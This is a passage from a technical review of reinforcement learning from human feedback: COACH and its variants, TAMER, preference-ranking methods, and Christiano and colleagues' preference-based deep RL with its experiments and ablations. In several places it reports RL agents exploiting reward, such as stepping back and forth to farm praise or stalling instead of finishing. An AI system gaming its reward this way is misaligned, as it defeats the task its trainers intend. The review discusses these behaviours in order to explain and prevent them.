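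In another respect, the condition is demanding. Q(s, a) depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so a trainer would have to look inside the agent to know it exactly. People instead estimate the policy by watching, and a trainer who wrongly believes that the agent has mastered a move may stop praising it too soon. No experiment has established that people's feedback meets the condition. The dog experiment tested only how feedback for a single step changed with the dog's history.

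### Late feedback and long sequences

TAMER spreads each signal over the recent steps according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one. Real-time COACH, the version for fast-moving agents, assumes a fixed delay of d steps and then uses an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent policy gradients that fades with age:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

θ ← θ + αfe

The state and action are those from d steps ago, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. Feedback affects only one action when λ is 0, but it can affect a long sequence of actions when λ is near 1.

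COACH can keep several traces at once and let the trainer choose between them. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Its buttons for +1 and −1 used a λ of 0.95, so an action one second before the one the trainer was judging received about 21 per cent as much credit. A third button sent +4 with a λ of 0.9999, which gave an action a full minute earlier about 83 per cent as much. The trainer could use this button to reward an entire sequence of actions after it had succeeded.

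### COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a grid

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the three algorithms on an 8-by-5 grid with simulated feedback. Reaching the goal was worth 5 points, and each of the six squares on the direct route cost 1 point, so the agent had to go round. Each type of feedback suited one of the algorithms. "Task" feedback was the game's own points. "Action" feedback added a fixed +1 for every correct move. "Improvement" feedback was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. The researchers ran every combination 99 times, and these were the results:

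| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace; reasonable with λ at 0.9, but slower than Q-learning |
| Action | Failed, because it collected praise instead of finishing | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement | Struggled for most of training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never reached the goal in time | Best of the three |

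COACH was the only algorithm that could handle all three types of feedback, although it needed an eligibility trace for the first. In the median run with improvement feedback, TAMER caught up after about ten attempts, but it failed throughout in 29 per cent of runs.

That failure rate is weak evidence about TAMER as Knox and Stone designed it. The simplified version in this test added every signal to a running total for the action, whereas the original adjusts a prediction towards each signal. COACH also had an unrealistically good teacher, because no person could calculate exact advantages from the agent's policy.

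Shah and colleagues argue that TAMER could in principle learn from advantage feedback. Within a state, an action's advantage differs from its value only by a constant, so the action with the highest advantage also has the highest value. However, TAMER would have to track the advantages as they changed, and it had difficulty in Shah and colleagues' 10-by-10 grid. Q-learning appeared to succeed there, so Q-learning's poor performance in the earlier test may have depended on the task or the settings.

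### Training a robot

The researchers then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to respond to a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The robot could drive forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. The trainer gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller. The researchers wrote the image features by hand, and the trainer could not see these features.

COACH learned five behaviours with the same settings, each in less than two minutes, including the time taken to check that the behaviour worked:

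- follow the ball
- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- drive to the cylinder

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in stages. For going back and forth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then to do the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went from one to the other. For the last behaviour, the trainer used *lure training*, a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. The trainer then gave a single +4 to reinforce the whole approach, and afterwards the robot could find the cylinder without the ball.

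TAMER learned the first three behaviours but neither of the staged ones. It tended to lose old skills when it learned new ones, so the trainer had to teach the old ones again. After learning about the cylinder, for example, the robot had forgotten some of what it knew about the ball and drifted off course. Lure training failed because TAMER gave credit only to actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the signal, so the trainer could not reward a long sequence.

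One of the researchers did all the training, deliberately using the techniques that COACH was designed to support. The study therefore shows that COACH can learn quickly from noisy camera images, but not how well an ordinary person could teach it. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and give no success rates.

### How praise made TAMER unlearn

To find out why TAMER forgot, the researchers set up a case in which it reliably did. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. With only the ball in view, the trainer taught it to stay still by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. TAMER added these presses up into one large signal. The trainer then taught the robot to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the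 trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward.

This happened because TAMER corrects its prediction towards each new signal. Suppose that, with both objects in view, it predicts 8 for staying and 5 for moving forward. One press sends +1, so the prediction error is −7. At a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for staying drops to 4.5, which is lower than the prediction for moving forward. Without the press, the robot would have stayed where it was, because TAMER doesn't update its predictions when the trainer gives no feedback.

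A trainer who praises a familiar action less will eventually cause this problem. COACH avoids it because it uses feedback to adjust the policy, so even faint praise makes an action more likely. MacGlashan and colleagues believe that declining praise also caused the forgetting they saw on the robot. COACH used the same image features, so the features are less likely to have been the cause.

### Deep COACH

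The TurtleBot's policy was a simple linear function of features that the researchers had designed for the ball and the cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced this function with a neural network that learned from screen images in the video game Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, the paper's Deep COACH algorithm began by training part of the network to compress images, using 10,000 images from random play.

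Deep COACH also stores and reuses feedback. Each stored item is a window of up to ten steps that ends with the step the trainer judged. At every time step, the agent samples 16 windows, computes a trace for each, and updates the policy with the average of the traces. Because the policy may have changed since a window was recorded, the update gives more weight to actions that have become more likely.

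Another change makes the agent respond visibly to feedback. Arumugam and colleagues thought trainers would give up if they had to repeat themselves many times before seeing any effect. Deep COACH therefore pushes the policy towards giving all actions similar probabilities, so that a few signals can change which action is most likely. The agent always takes the most likely action, because random choices would make its behaviour hard to judge. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their update requires random choices, so COACH's convergence result does not carry over directly.

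Two of the researchers trained agents on two tasks in a square room, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. In the first task, the agent had to reach a gold block in the middle. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER did so consistently after a few attempts, while the original linear COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, whatever feedback it received. In the second task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned to do this, Deep TAMER made slower rounds with frequent stops, and linear COACH showed no regular pattern. Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes for each task.

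Deep COACH also forgot some of what it had learned. Late in the patrol task it sometimes cut across the room, though it nearly always recovered after a few more updates. In some of Deep TAMER's runs the forgetting was permanent. Trainers gave Deep COACH less and less feedback as it improved, which Arumugam and colleagues regard as a sign that feedback depends on the agent's policy. But the trainers were researchers who expected that pattern, and there were only five runs of the first task and three of the second.

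Deep COACH also depends on having enough feedback to average out mistakes. *CANDERE-COACH* tested it with a programmed teacher that gave wrong labels up to 40 per cent of the time. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH still learned Cart Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, at the highest error rate, but slowly. When 40 per cent of labels are wrong, the average signal is still correct but only a fifth as strong as it would be without errors. With limited feedback, the agent's performance deteriorated and it lost skills it had gained.

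The teacher in these tests used fixed labels, praising an action only if it matched an expert policy, so COACH was not tested with the kind of feedback it was built for. The proposed noise filter would also have trouble with such feedback. It assumes that each action in a given state has one correct label, and it reverses the labels that fit its predictions least well. If a trainer praised a mediocre move early on and punished it later, the filter could treat the higher standard as a labeling error.

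### Adding a discount factor

Shah and colleagues identified a different weakness, which arises even when the feedback is perfect. COACH gives equal weight to updates at every step of an attempt, as though the discount factor were 1, but the policy gradient for a discounted task gives less weight to later steps.

The paper's example is a choice between two paths. Going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor of γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so right is better whenever γ is below 0.6. At γ = 0.5, for example, left is worth 9. If the trainer gives these points as feedback, COACH learns to go left whatever the value of γ.

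Shah and colleagues' variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, starts a new trace at the beginning of each attempt, does not let it fade, and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ:

θ ← θ + αγᵗfe

They proved that this works for three types of feedback. If the trainer reports the task's immediate rewards, the trace adds later rewards to the credit for earlier actions, so each action is credited with its return. If the trainer gives advantages, each action is credited with only its own advantage, because the advantages of later actions average to zero under the agent's policy. The third type is a fixed label of 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other. They criticise COACH under all three types in their summary, but accept in their detailed analysis that it should converge under advantage feedback. The weakness matters when trainers do not give the feedback that COACH assumes.

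E-COACH would be hard to use on a robot like the TurtleBot. With 30 decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, feedback given ten seconds into an attempt would have about 5 per cent of the weight of feedback given at the start. Shah and colleagues tested it only with simulated feedback on a grid, where it learned from all three types of feedback.

Their proof for fixed labels also assumes that an agent can keep earning 1 for correct actions forever. When a task ends at the goal, the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found can return. Suppose the agent is three steps away and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or 2.97, while stepping forward and back indefinitely earns about 50. A trainer who gave advantages would not create this incentive, because an agent already heading for the goal would earn nothing for stepping forward and be punished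 for stepping back.

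## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: the method

TAMER, SABL and COACH all require an assumption about what a trainer means by a single "good" or "+1". A comparison needs less interpretation, because the person only says which of two behaviours is better. If the person's standards rise during training, the higher standard usually applies to both behaviours. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train deep neural networks in 2017, building on work by two groups that had tried the idea on small problems.

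### Ranking whole runs

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small robots. The desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm, so an expert may be unable to write a reward for one robot or show it what to do. In their system, a robot runs a policy from start to finish and the expert ranks the run against earlier ones. The robot then uses the rankings to estimate how good a new policy would be.

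The estimate needs some description of each run. The weights of the robot's neural network are a poor choice, because a tiny change to one weight can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows. The system instead groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, and describes a run by the share of time, u, that the robot spent in each cluster. The score of a run is a weighted sum:

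J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

The algorithm looks for weights that give each preferred run a higher score than the run it beat. If readings at the goal have a weight of 1, those beside a wall −1 and the rest 0, a run that spends 30 per cent of its time at the goal and 10 per cent beside a wall scores 0.2. In a simulated maze, with a program standing in for the expert, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. A search that used the rankings without learning a score needed 140.

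*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of rankings by choosing more carefully which run to show the expert next. Many sets of weights fit the expert's first few answers. Under each set, APRIL scores the candidate policy's run and the expert's current favourite, and keeps the higher score. It then averages these scores across the sets. A candidate that scores very highly under some weights is worth showing even if it scores poorly under others, since the expert can always keep the current favourite. On Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration.

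### Modelling a person's competence

APRIL left mistaken rankings to future work. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, described a person's competence by a threshold, δ. Let z be the true value of the first run minus that of the second. If the gap is larger than δ, the person always picks the better run. If it is smaller, the probability of picking the first run is

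P = ½ + z ÷ (2δ)

With δ at 0.5, a gap of 0.25 gives a 75 per cent chance of a correct answer. The agent does not know δ, which may change if the person has a change of mind or someone else takes over. It therefore treats δ as a new random number between 0 and M for every answer. Averaging over those values gives

P = ½ + (z ÷ 2M) × (1 + ln(M ÷ |z|))

When M is 1, a gap of 0.25 gives a probability of about 80 per cent, and a gap of 1 or more gives certainty. With a larger M, the agent treats the person's feedback as less reliable.

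Setting M high backfired in a simulated grid world. Simulated users of the same competence made more mistakes when the agent underestimated their competence, because it learned more slowly from their answers and kept showing them poor runs that were hard to tell apart.

In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tried the same error model on a real robot and judged its behaviour themselves. In one of five sessions, the judge wrongly preferred a run that spent much less time at the goal. The robot's policy got worse but recovered after one more answer.

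### Comparing short clips

In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole runs with short clips, typically of 10 steps. Both clips start from the same state. The model assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would have done. If d₁ and d₂ are the average distances of the two clips from the target policy's behaviour, the probability that the expert prefers the first is

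P = Φ((d₂ − d₁) ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how noisy the answers are. With σ at 1, a difference of 1 gives an 84 per cent chance of a correct answer. At a difference of 5, the chance of a mistake is about 1 in 3.5 million.

The system draws two policies that fit the answers so far and runs both from a possible starting state. If their clips differ enough, it shows them to the expert. A more selective version estimates how much each answer would change the system's beliefs. On Mountain Car, 50 of its queries were more useful than 500 random ones.

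Wilson and colleagues needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state, and a way to pick sensible starting states. Their expert was a program that answered according to the model's own formula, so the experiments did not test whether people compare clips that way.

### Why these methods did not scale

A single answer about a 1,000-step run of Mountain Car does not show which part of the run the expert liked. Akrour and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that the expert might like only a fragment, and they later acknowledged that watching whole runs could make mistakes more likely. Whole runs also take longer to watch, and Christiano and colleagues said they required about ten times as much human time per comparison.

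A second obstacle was how the earlier systems described behaviour. Christiano and colleagues say that Akrour's systems relied on hand-coded features, which is true of some experiments. For the one with the real robot, the researchers defined 16 states by hand. The 2011 and 2012 systems built their clusters automatically, but the number of clusters grows exponentially as they become finer. The 2011 robot had only eight infrared sensors and two motors, so the researchers could keep the number of clusters below 1,000. The 2017 Atari agents received four 84-by-84-pixel images, or 28,224 numbers, at every step.

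Wilson and colleagues also used hand-made features, and their model relied on the Euclidean distance between trajectories. According to *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such a model works properly only when a few numbers describe the state. Two game screens, for example, can differ in hundreds of pixels without either showing better play.

### Three processes at once

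Christiano and colleagues kept Akrour's plan of learning a score and then optimising it, and combined it with Wilson's short clips. They replaced the hand-made features and clusters with a neural network that learns a reward, r̂, for each step. On the robot tasks, r̂ depends on the current observation and action, and on Atari it depends on the last four images. Three processes run at the same time:

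1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system takes pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a rater, who compares them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the agent starts using the updated model.

These processes run asynchronously, so the agent can practise for many hours on a few hours of human judgement. The rater's reaction time no longer matters, because the rater judges a recording rather than the agent's live behaviour.

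Christiano and colleagues told the raters to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, so the raters, unlike TAMER's trainers, did not have to foresee an action's consequences. The agent accounted for long-term consequences itself, using a discount factor of 0.99 on Atari and 0.995 on the robot tasks.

The reward model keeps changing during training, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which other researchers had already used successfully with changing rewards. On the robot tasks they also adjusted the bonus for varied behaviour so that the agent would keep exploring as the rewards changed.

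Clips lasted 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks and about 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, on Atari. Raters shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was going on, while the time they needed for longer clips grew in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which rating time was still proportional to length.

Unlike Wilson's clips, the two clips almost never start from the same state, so one may look better only because the agent started in a stronger position. Atari raters therefore had instructions to ignore how the agent had got into that position, including how many lives it had left. They also had to play the game for five minutes before they began rating.

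### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number for each step, but the rater gives only a choice between two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects the two. It gives each item a positive strength, s, and assumes that the first item wins with probability s₁ ÷ (s₁ + s₂). Rewards can be negative, so Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards in each clip to get a total, R, and use exp(R), which is always positive, as the clip's strength:

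P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, just as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. If the totals are 2 and 1, the strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or 0.73.

To fit the model, the system adjusts r̂ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. For each comparison, μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer. They are 1 and 0 if the rater chose the first clip, and 0 and 1 if the rater chose the second. The loss is a sum over all the comparisons:

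loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(first preferred) + μ₂ ln P(second preferred)]

In the example, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater chose the first clip and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. Reducing the loss pushes up the predicted rewards in the chosen clip and pushes down those in the other. Every step in a clip gets the same push, so the model cannot learn from one comparison which moment decided the rater's choice. As with TAMER's spread-out credit, it needs many examples to find the important moments.

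Raters could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". For a tie, μ₁ and μ₂ were both set to 0.5, so the loss was lowest when the two totals were equal. The system discarded pairs marked "can't tell". In the pendulum task, two fallen pendulums were a tie, while a pendulum hidden off the side of the screen could make the clips impossible to compare. Recording "can't tell" as a tie would have taught the model that two behaviours were equally good when the rater had no opinion. But discarding these pairs meant the model learned nothing directly from the situations people found hardest to judge.

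### Allowing for random answers

In the basic Bradley-Terry model, as in the earlier models of Wilson and Akrour, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips grows. But a rater can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, rather than estimating the rate from their raters' answers. Half of these random answers would pick the first clip, which gives the 0.05. In the example, the adjustment lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71. P′ stays between 0.05 and 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

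The cap limits how much one wrong label can distort the reward model. The table shows what happens when the rater picks the clip with the lower predicted total. "Pull" is the rate at which the loss falls as the two totals move closer together, so it measures how strongly the label changes the model:

| Difference in predicted totals | Loss without the 10% assumption | Loss with it | Pull without it | Pull with it |
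|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

Without the assumption, the model would change most in response to the answers it predicted were least likely, which include the rater's worst mistakes. The assumption limits what any single answer can add to the loss to 3.00, and an answer that contradicts a very confident prediction has almost no effect on the model. When the two predicted rewards are close, an answer still has most of its normal effect, which is appropriate because the rater may well be right.

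The formula limits the effect of an answer that strongly contradicts the model, whether the rater or the model is wrong. If the model confidently ranks the worse clip higher, a correct answer has as little effect as a slip would. Christiano and colleagues also used regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, which discourages such extreme predictions. They set aside 1/e of the comparisons, or about 37 per cent, to test each network, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on these comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

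### Choosing what to ask and when

The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. The system rescales each network's rewards separately and then averages them.

The system also uses the ensemble to choose queries. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and each network predicts the probability that the rater will prefer the first clip. The rater sees the pairs on which these predictions vary most. If the networks predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair and 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 for another, the system asks about the first. All three predictions for the second pair are close to even, so the networks would probably learn less from the rater's answer. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and it made performance worse on some tasks. They would have preferred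 to estimate the usefulness of each answer, as APRIL had tried to do. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues still listed the choice of queries as an important research challenge.

Disagreement also has a blind spot. If all three networks make the same confident mistake, the system has no reason to ask about it.

TAMER's trainers gave less feedback as training went on, whether or not the agent still needed it. Christiano and colleagues planned a decline. Before the agent had learned anything, raters compared clips of its random behaviour, which provided a quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks and 500 on Atari. After that, the labelling rate on the robot tasks was proportional to

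2,000,000 ÷ (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate falls to half after 2 million frames and to a third after 4 million. This schedule gives the agent a reasonable reward model from the start and saves some labels for situations it meets only once it has improved. With human raters the decline was only approximate, because they worked at uneven speeds.

On Atari, the system trained the reward model on the first comparisons before the agent began to learn, because learning from an untrained model might give the agent bad habits it could not unlearn. The system kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would have enough influence.

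### Removing clues about the goal

An agent can sometimes infer the goal without any feedback, from the conditions that end an attempt. Many simulated robot tasks end when the robot falls over, and Atari games end when the player runs out of lives. If predicted rewards are mostly positive, an agent will learn to avoid falling so that it can keep collecting them, even if no rater has ever compared a fall with anything else.

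Christiano and colleagues therefore removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour. On the robot tasks, the attempt continued after a fall, and they added a penalty for falling to the task's true reward. The agent could not see this reward and had to learn about it from comparisons. On Atari, the game still restarted, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over, so it experienced one continuous game. They also covered the score with a black rectangle and hid the speedometer in the driving game Enduro.

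Removing the episode endings also avoids the stalling that Knox and Stone had found with human reward. Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward, because adding 3 to the reward for every step raises the total of each 25-step clip by 75 and leaves every predicted preference unchanged. That extra reward would encourage stalling only if the task could end early. Christiano and colleagues scaled the predicted reward to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. The Atari value let them keep the settings they used for learning from the game's own score.

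### What the model assumes about raters

The formula assumes that a rater's preference depends on the sum of the rewards in each clip. It weights every step equally, so it doesn't matter whether something good happens at the beginning or the end. Christiano and colleagues note that they could have discounted later steps instead. The sum also cannot represent a rater who judges a clip mainly by its best moment.

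A sum of rewards can express a preference for steady performance, because the reward for each step need not be proportional to what the rater sees. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a red dot. The instructions said that staying at a medium distance was better than being near for a while and then far away. If the reward is minus the distance, two steps at distances of 0 and 2 total −2, the same as two steps at a distance of 1. If the reward is minus the square of the distance, the totals are −4 and −2, so staying at a distance of 1 scores higher, as the instructions required.

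The system also assumes that all raters share one reward function, because it puts their answers in a single database and fits one model to them. The model therefore does not distinguish differences in taste between raters from uncertainty in each rater's choice. If 70 per cent of raters always prefer the first clip and 30 per cent always prefer the second, the basic Bradley-Terry formula fits best with a difference of about 0.85 between the clips' total rewards. It gives the same difference if every rater finds the choice hard and picks the first clip 70 per cent of the time.

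Cobot had avoided conflicts between users' tastes by learning a separate policy for each user. Christiano and colleagues could pool answers more safely because they decided what the agent should do and told the raters how to judge it. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, raters had to compare how far the robot had moved to the right and use its height to break near-ties. Such rules leave less room for personal taste, but whoever writes them must know in enough detail what the agent should do.

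## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: results

Unlike COACH, this method came with no proof that it converges. A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper noted that it offered "little theory and no guarantees", but recommended it partly for its experiments.

Most of those experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. The agent never received this reward, but the researchers used it to measure how well the agent learned. They also used it to build a synthetic oracle, a program that answers each query by choosing the clip that earned more true reward. The oracle makes no mistakes, so human raters can be judged against it. As a benchmark, the researchers trained ordinary reinforcement-learning agents that received the true reward at every step.

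### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks all ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Two involved balancing one or two pendulums on a cart, and one involved moving a robot arm to a target. In each of the other five, a different robot (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah or Ant) had to travel to the right.

The original versions of these tasks also penalise a robot for using large forces at its joints. A rater cannot see forces in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties. This made the comparison with the true reward fairer, but it also meant the experiments did not test goals that raters cannot see.

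Raters answered 700 queries for each task, which takes about 35 to 58 minutes at 3 to 5 seconds per query. Most were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. For Reacher (the robot arm) and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. On all eight tasks, agents trained with these labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although their progress was less steady. Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful, depending on the task.

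With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the learned reward gave the agent more guidance. A reward model tends to assign positive reward to anything that usually comes before success, so the agent can earn reward for getting into a good position. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a similar effect in Pong and Breakout, where the model learned to anticipate rewards.

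In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could also come from the relative scale of the rewards or the adjusted bonus for varied behaviour, which would be less interesting explanations. They did not test these explanations separately.

Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot. The instructions told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to compare speed only if both or neither were upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the instruction. The improvement may therefore owe as much to the researchers' instructions as to the raters' judgement. Synthetic labels that followed the same priorities might have done equally well, but the researchers did not test this.

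### Seven Atari games

For each Atari game, human raters answered 5,500 queries. The agents trained for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play, and the raters saw at most 0.55 per cent of that play.

In their text, Christiano and colleagues say they compared these results with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels. Those numbers appear to come from the robot experiments by mistake, since the discussion of individual games refers to 3,300 labels. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* lists the 2017 scores at 3,300 and 5,500 labels, and these are evidently from the synthetic runs. It also gives the average scores of a professional game tester, though not for Space Invaders:

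| Game | What counted as good play | Score with 3,300 synthetic labels | Score with 5,500 synthetic labels | Game tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shooting enemy ships and avoiding their fire | 10,000 | 10,000 | 16,204 |
| Pong | Knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle | 20 | 20 | −8 |
| Seaquest | Shooting fish and submarines, collecting divers, keeping enough air | 800 | 1,200 | 74,374 |
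| Qbert | Changing the colour of blocks without falling off or hitting enemies | 5,000 | 13,000 | 89,210 |
| Breakout | Breaking blocks with a ball and not letting it drop | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| Enduro | Passing other cars | 0 | 0 | 641 |

On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. The Pong score was one point short of the maximum. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained with synthetic labels learned more slowly but eventually did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The low Seaquest score therefore reflects the limits of the reinforcement-learning algorithm as well as the labels.

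Agents trained on synthetic labels never matched those trained on the true reward in Space Invaders or Breakout. They still improved substantially, and often passed the first level of Space Invaders. Christiano and colleagues report a Breakout score of 20, "or 50 with enough labels", where "enough" presumably means more than 5,500.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), three members of the team, describe the weaker results more harshly in *Learning through human feedback*. They write that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout. They may have meant the runs with human raters, since the agents did learn from synthetic labels in both games.

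The Qbert agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to judge. The oracle labelled clips using the hidden score rather than what was on the screen, and its labels were enough to train a fairly good agent. The clips were perhaps too short for people to judge reliably.

Enduro, a driving game, had the opposite result. An agent that moves at random rarely passes another car, so one trained on the true reward has little to learn from. The oracle's feedback has the same problem, since the oracle rates two clips as equal when neither earns points. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the true reward with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, and did about as well as DQN, a different algorithm that also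 learned from the true reward.

### How much human labels were worth

On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. The results from 5,500 human labels were often similar to those from about 3,300 synthetic labels, or 40 per cent fewer.

Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Raters make mistakes, different contractors working on the same run may disagree, and the contractors worked at uneven rates. Because they signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, many labels could arrive while the agent was behaving in one particular way, and few while it was learning something new. The oracle answered immediately and kept to the planned schedule. On Hopper, one contractor's departure from the schedule made the agent's progress visibly irregular.

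Christiano and colleagues did not measure how much each of these mattered, but a rough calculation shows how much of the gap random mistakes could explain. If a fraction e of labels is wrong at random, the average signal falls to 1 − 2e of its full strength. The random variation in the labels does not shrink with it, so learning the same thing takes about 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. At the 5 per cent error rate that their model implies, 5,500 human labels would be equivalent to about 4,500 correct ones, which accounts for a little under half of the gap. Mistakes alone would explain the whole gap if about 11 per cent of labels were wrong.

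Each human result also comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Deep reinforcement learning can succeed or fail by chance, as Matthew Rahtz found when he independently tried to reproduce the work. His *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes training an agent to move a dot to the centre of a square. After it worked, he repeated the run three times with the same settings, and only one of the three succeeded.

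The failure on Qbert and the success on Enduro could therefore be partly due to luck, although the paper's explanations for both are plausible. The broader finding that human labels are usually somewhat less useful than perfect ones is more reliable because it held across many tasks.

### New behaviours

Christiano and colleagues then taught three behaviours for which the tasks had no reward function. They gave the feedback themselves and kept the settings from the earlier experiments:

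- Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips, landing upright each time and then starting another. This took 900 queries and less than an hour of the rater's time.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward while standing on one leg, after 800 queries and also in under an hour.
- An Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars. After about 1,300 queries and 4 million frames of play, it stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of the game, though changes in the background confused it.

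According to OpenAI, the agent needed about 70 hours of simulated experience to learn the backflip. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of video, so the rater saw about 1 per cent of that experience at most.

The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It multiplied the robot's backward rotation speed by a factor that depended mainly on the robot's height. The robot trained with this function did flip, but OpenAI describes it as "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on human feedback. This is a fair comparison of the time needed to specify one behaviour, but it leaves out the work of building the human-feedback system.

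The researchers had no true reward to measure these agents against, so they could only judge them by watching. The same people gave the feedback and decided whether the training had worked. The results show that someone familiar with the system can teach it something new in about an hour, but they don't show how well a contractor would do from a written description.

One result has independent support from Rahtz, whose code, published as *learning from human preferences*, includes an Enduro agent that he trained from human preferences to stay alongside other cars.

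### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time to find out what each contributed. The labels were synthetic, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, so these tests measure how well the algorithm learns from perfect answers, not how easily people can give them.

On the robot tasks, the researchers replaced the 1.5-second clips with single frames. Performance fell considerably, and they estimate that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A clip contains 15 to 60 steps, so each comparison gives the model information about many more situations than a comparison of single frames would. Longer clips gave less information per frame because the rater still made only one choice, but the rater's time is scarcer than frames.

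The test may understate the advantage of clips for human raters. The oracle can calculate the reward for a single frame exactly, while a person may not be able to tell from a still picture which way a robot is moving. On Atari, the added context often made longer clips easier for raters to compare.

In another test, the oracle reported each clip's true total reward instead of comparing clips, and the model learned to predict that score. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though they contain less information than scores and show only which of two clips is better. The researchers think scores did worse because the size of the rewards varied so much. The model was trained to minimise squared errors, so a 10 per cent error on a clip worth 100 points counted 10,000 times as much as a 10 per cent error on a clip worth 1 point. A model trained this way can fit a few large rewards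 closely but miss the small differences that matter early in training.

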